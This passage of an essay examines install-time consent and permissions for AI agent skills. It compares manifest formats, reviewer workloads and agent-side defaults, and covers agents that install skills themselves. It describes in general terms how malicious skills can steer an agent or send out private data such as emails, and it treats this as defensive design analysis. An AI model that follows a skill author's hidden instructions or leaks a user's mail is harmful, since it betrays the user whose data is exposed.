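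The other kind is a manifest that software can read. *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists the files a skill may read or change, the websites it may contact and whether it may use the shell. Its example blocks every website except those named. It also stops skills from changing files that hold standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md.

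| Part of the screen | Skill header today | NVIDIA's card template | OWASP's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pre-approved tools | Prose, under risks | Files, websites, shell and tools |
| Signs of harmful intent | None | Link to a scan report | Scan result |
| Version, checker and date | Version, if the author adds it | Version, with links to evidence | All three |
| Not checked | None | Known limitations | None |
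| Narrower option | None | None | None |

None of these formats has a place for a narrower option. They describe what a skill needs for everything it does, but the user may want only some of its features. An author could list "sort by subject" and "sort by full text" as separate features with separate permissions, and an installer could then show each one as a button.

The formats also describe access in terms that don't fit email well. OWASP's manifest could allow Inbox Sorter to contact the email service, but the same permission would cover reading, moving and sending. The email provider or the agent's email tool would have to separate those actions.

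A card or manifest doesn't restrict anything by itself. In one of NVIDIA's model risk statements, a skill "must not write outside that directory". This is only the author's promise unless the agent enforces it, though a user could easily take it for a limit. A signature doesn't enforce it either. NVIDIA explains that signing shows whether the shipped skill is the one reviewers saw, while scanning checks whether its contents appear safe.

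### Dividing the decisions

The install screen should leave out any decision that has the same answer for everyone. The table gives one way to divide the work.

| Who decides | What they decide | For Inbox Sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Which skills nobody should install | Removes a version that reviewers find copying emails to a stranger |
| Agent | What a skill can't do unless the user allows it | Blocks sending, deleting, other files and websites |
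| User | What depends on their own data, work and tolerance for risk | Chooses between subject lines and whole emails |

Li and colleagues recommend that marketplaces review every skill before listing it. The marketplace should block skills that reviewers have confirmed as malicious, because no user benefits from installing one. It shouldn't block skills just for having wide reach, because administrators would lose tools like Server Caretaker.

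Reach can still help reviewers decide where to look. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings with access to both login details and the network, and 628 with the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted outside content and a way to send data out. They call both groups small enough to read by hand, which is true of their sample. But if ClawHub's 65,175 listings had the same proportions, its reviewers would have to read about 4,100 skills in the first group and 6,500 in the second.

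The lethal trifecta also suggests a default for the agent. A mailbox contains private data, and anyone can put text into it by sending an email, so an email skill starts with two of the three ingredients. The agent should withhold the third, a way to send data out, unless the user has a reason to allow it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's access to what its current task needs, and makes whoever controls the product responsible for isolating the agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is now practical because an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. An agent asked to sort an inbox would get a mailbox login but no cloud passwords. A malicious skill can't trick the agent into revealing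 a password it never received. The approach is weakest where software turns the request into permissions, since a vague request could produce permissions that are too broad.

Li and colleagues would also require the user's explicit confirmation before anything changes the agent's memory or settings. For most skills, it would be better to refuse such changes by default. Inbox Sorter, for example, has no reason to make them, so a prompt would only give the user a chance to approve one by mistake.

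### The case for not asking users at all

There is a serious argument that ordinary users shouldn't see an install screen. Most people ignored Android's permission list, most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, and people who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment blocked the least overreach. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises reading all of a stranger's skill, including its scripts and any web addresses, before using it. That is sensible advice for a programmer, but hardly anyone could give consent if they had to do this first.

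Asking users for consent can also shift blame to them. After a theft, a marketplace could argue that the user had accepted the risk on the install screen. If experts decided instead, they would have more reason to get it right, and users' safety would not depend on reading 130 words when they are busy.

This argument seems right about malice. Users can't judge an author's intent better than reviewers who have studied the files, and they shouldn't have to. It also seems right about technical limits, such as whether a script may change a startup file.

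The case for letting the marketplace decide for users is weaker where people want different things. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone booking through a small specialist agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport. One person's mailbox may hold only newsletters, while a doctor's holds messages from patients. The marketplace doesn't know what a user's mailbox contains, and it may also have an interest in the decision because it gains from installations.

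The best compromise is probably to ask users rarely. An agent with strict defaults needs to ask only when a skill requires more than those defaults allow. About half of the listings that Pandey and colleagues scanned scored zero for exposure, and most of those could probably install without a question. The agent would still have to enforce its limits on them, since at least 1,250 of them had some elevated capability. People would then see fewer screens, which should slow habituation, and each screen would concern a choice that only they can make.

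### When the agent installs the skill

In some cases no person sees the install screen. Gen Digital, the security company behind the scanner Agent Trust Hub, suggests telling an OpenClaw agent once to "Always check the safety of a skill" with its service. In its example, the user later asks for cheap flights, and the agent finds a skill for the job, checks it and reports a critical threat. The company instructs the agent to proceed if the severity is "SAFE" and to advise caution otherwise.

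Other projects would make this easier. specification.website describes a draft convention, led by the internet company Cloudflare, for publishing skills where any agent can find them. Each entry lists a name, type, description, address and digital fingerprint, but no permissions, so an agent couldn't compare what two skills can access before downloading them. In an example from NVIDIA, a developer wants to know who wrote a skill and what it accesses, and the agent loads the skill card along with the skill, "so no manual auditing per install is required". The agent may use the card, but the developer still has to open it to learn anything from it.

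The user in the flight example agreed to a search and to a rule about checking skills, but they never learned that the skill existed, so they didn't agree to let its author's instructions direct their agent. The agent can't consent for them, because the data at risk belongs to the user. In practice, the company that sets the threshold for "SAFE" makes the decision.

This also makes the score's errors more important. A person may notice that a flight-search skill doesn't need access to a mailbox, but an agent that follows only the lookup rule will install anything that passes. In the earlier catalogue with a 5% base rate, 2.5% of the skills that the LLM scanner cleared had a problem. If an agent chose 20 such skills at random over a year, the chance that at least one had a problem would be about 40%.

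People can reasonably delegate installation if they set limits first. The Singapore Consensus offers the suitable principle that an agent should need explicit authorisation for wider access, even if it received broad permissions at setup. An agent could install a unit converter that runs without access to files or the network, tell the user afterwards and remove it when the job is done. Inbox Sorter would expose the user's mail to a stranger's instructions, so the agent would have to stop and show the install screen, with buttons that the agent can't press.
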